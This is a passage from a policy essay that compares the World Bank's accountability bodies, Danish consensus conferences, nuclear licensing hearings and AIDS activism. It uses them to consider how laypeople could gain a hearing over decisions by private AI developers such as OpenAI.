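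In 2026 the Bank's board overruled the Ombudsman, a decision that the TriplePundit opinion article *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) calls unprecedented. The Ombudsman's head resigned over the decision, according to Bank Information Center's *BIC’s Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). In June, according to the World Bank (2026), the Bank approved a merger of the Panel, the Ombudsman and a dispute resolution service into one body. A single body should be easier for complainants to find, but it will answer to a board that has just shown it is willing to reject a finding.

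### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark's parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, partly to inform the public about new technologies. From 1987 the board held consensus conferences, in which about 14 citizens spent two weekends learning about a subject and then questioned experts in public for several days. The citizens helped choose the questions and the experts, wrote their own conclusions, and presented them to politicians and the press. This gave them more control than participants had in the AI companies' experiments, where the company chose the subject.

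The first conference, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture, is the clearest case of influence on what researchers worked on. It took place while parliament was still deciding how to spend the money for a public research program running from 1987 to 1990. The citizens opposed genetic engineering of animals, and parliament then excluded it from the program. A later panel opposed irradiating food to preserve it, and parliament allowed the process only for dried spices.

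Most conferences had less effect. In 1998, Simon Joss found that members of parliament knew about the conferences and sometimes raised their conclusions, but they seldom determined legislation. Politicians could ignore a panel without giving reasons. It is hard to know whether the early panels changed legislators' minds or helped those who already agreed with them.

The board depended on the parliament it advised, and politicians can easily cut a forum that is useful to the public but that they can usually do without. The government dropped the board's grant in the 2012 budget, and the board survived only by becoming a nonprofit foundation that has to find its own projects and funding. The US Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in much the same way.

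### Rights to be heard at a private company

These cases show that laypeople can challenge technical decisions. However, none of the institutions was a private AI developer, and it matters how each group got a hearing.

The opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant had a legal right to a hearing. The National Environmental Policy Act wouldn't give a teacher in Ohio the same right against OpenAI, because it applies to federal agencies and OpenAI isn't one. It could apply if a federal agency had to approve something the company needed, such as a data center on federal land, but then the hearing would be about the land. If Congress required a license for the largest training runs, it could add a right to a hearing, as it did for reactors in 1954. Congress would also have to specify which subjects hearings could cover, or the licensing agency might limit them to accident risks, as the Atomic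 Energy Commission limited reactor hearings to radiation.

An AI company could set up its own version of the World Bank's Inspection Panel without waiting for Congress. Developers already publish safety frameworks, so OpenAI or Anthropic could let any two people who believe a breach of its framework has harmed them complain to an independent panel, which would investigate and report publicly to the board. The World Bank's Panel has a budget of $5.36 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The company should also let the panel recommend remedies, which the Bank did not. A critic of the 2028 target would still have no case unless the company also adopted rules on how it chooses its goals and whom it must consult, because a plan to automate AI research breaks no policy.

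AIDS activists started with no legal right to a say in research, but researchers needed their cooperation. AI developers need specific outsiders less often. A company that wants to test a diagnostic system needs hospitals and patients, so a patients' group could bargain over which diseases come first. But training a general model on a company's own computers doesn't require outsiders' consent in the same way, and one person cancelling a subscription makes no difference.

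### Paying for expertise

Since the early 1980s, Congress has barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying the costs of people who intervene in its hearings, so interveners need donors or volunteers. AIDS activists taught themselves the science, but only people with education, free time and some savings could do that for years, which largely explains who ended up speaking for everyone else. Cambridge and Denmark spread the opportunity more widely by choosing participants first and then bringing experts to them.

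An AI critic can't read the papers ten times, as Lein did, when a company doesn't publish its results, and no activist can repeat a frontier training run. A public fund could pay for lawyers, technical advisers and access to computing, with a body other than the company choosing the recipients. The fund wouldn't need to make every objector an expert. The Cambridge board answered the city council's question about local health after 100 hours of testimony and deliberation, and the Calvert Cliffs lawyers mainly needed to read a statute.

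Critics of AI companies have one advantage because experts disagree so openly. Ford's best witnesses worked for the AEC, and the activists' argument about drug trials came from a Yale professor. Some AI company employees have publicly asked for slower development. But the AEC's researchers testified at a hearing that the AEC was required to hold. An OpenAI researcher who wants to make similar criticisms has no such forum and, after the October dismissals, may be afraid to make them informally.

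### Allies with power, and timing

Almost every group that changed something had help from a body that could compel or refuse: a court, the US Congress, the Cambridge council, or the Danish parliament. The Panel found in favor of the Bolivian villagers, but no one could enforce a remedy, and the villagers apparently got nothing.

State attorneys general are the nearest equivalent for AI, though they need a law to enforce. A city would find it hard to copy Cambridge's moratorium. Harvard couldn't easily move its biology department out of town, so the city council could make it wait. A developer in San Francisco can train a model on computers in Texas or Abu Dhabi, so a local moratorium might affect little more than its office space. People without technical credentials would probably need a national government, or several states acting together, as their ally.

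Objectors also need to act before the money is spent. The Calvert Cliffs judges warned that changes to a plant become very expensive once it is built. Yet when opponents of another reactor asked the same court in 1972 to stop construction until the environmental review was complete, it rejected the request as premature, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972). By the time a court will hear an objection, it can be too late to change anything. The Danish panel of 1987 and the opponents of Arun III did better partly because nobody had yet committed the main funds.

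Drug trials gave activists more chances, because those who lost an argument over one trial could try again with the next. AI companies release models so often that critics of their testing or monitoring get similar chances. Critics of OpenAI's data centers or its 2028 target get fewer, because the company has already made enormous commitments to computing. The Cambridge board and council went from the moratorium to a law in seven months, so a citizens' board that began work in early 2027 could report well before March 2028. But unlike Harvard, which had to wait for Cambridge's answer, OpenAI wouldn't have to wait for the board's report.
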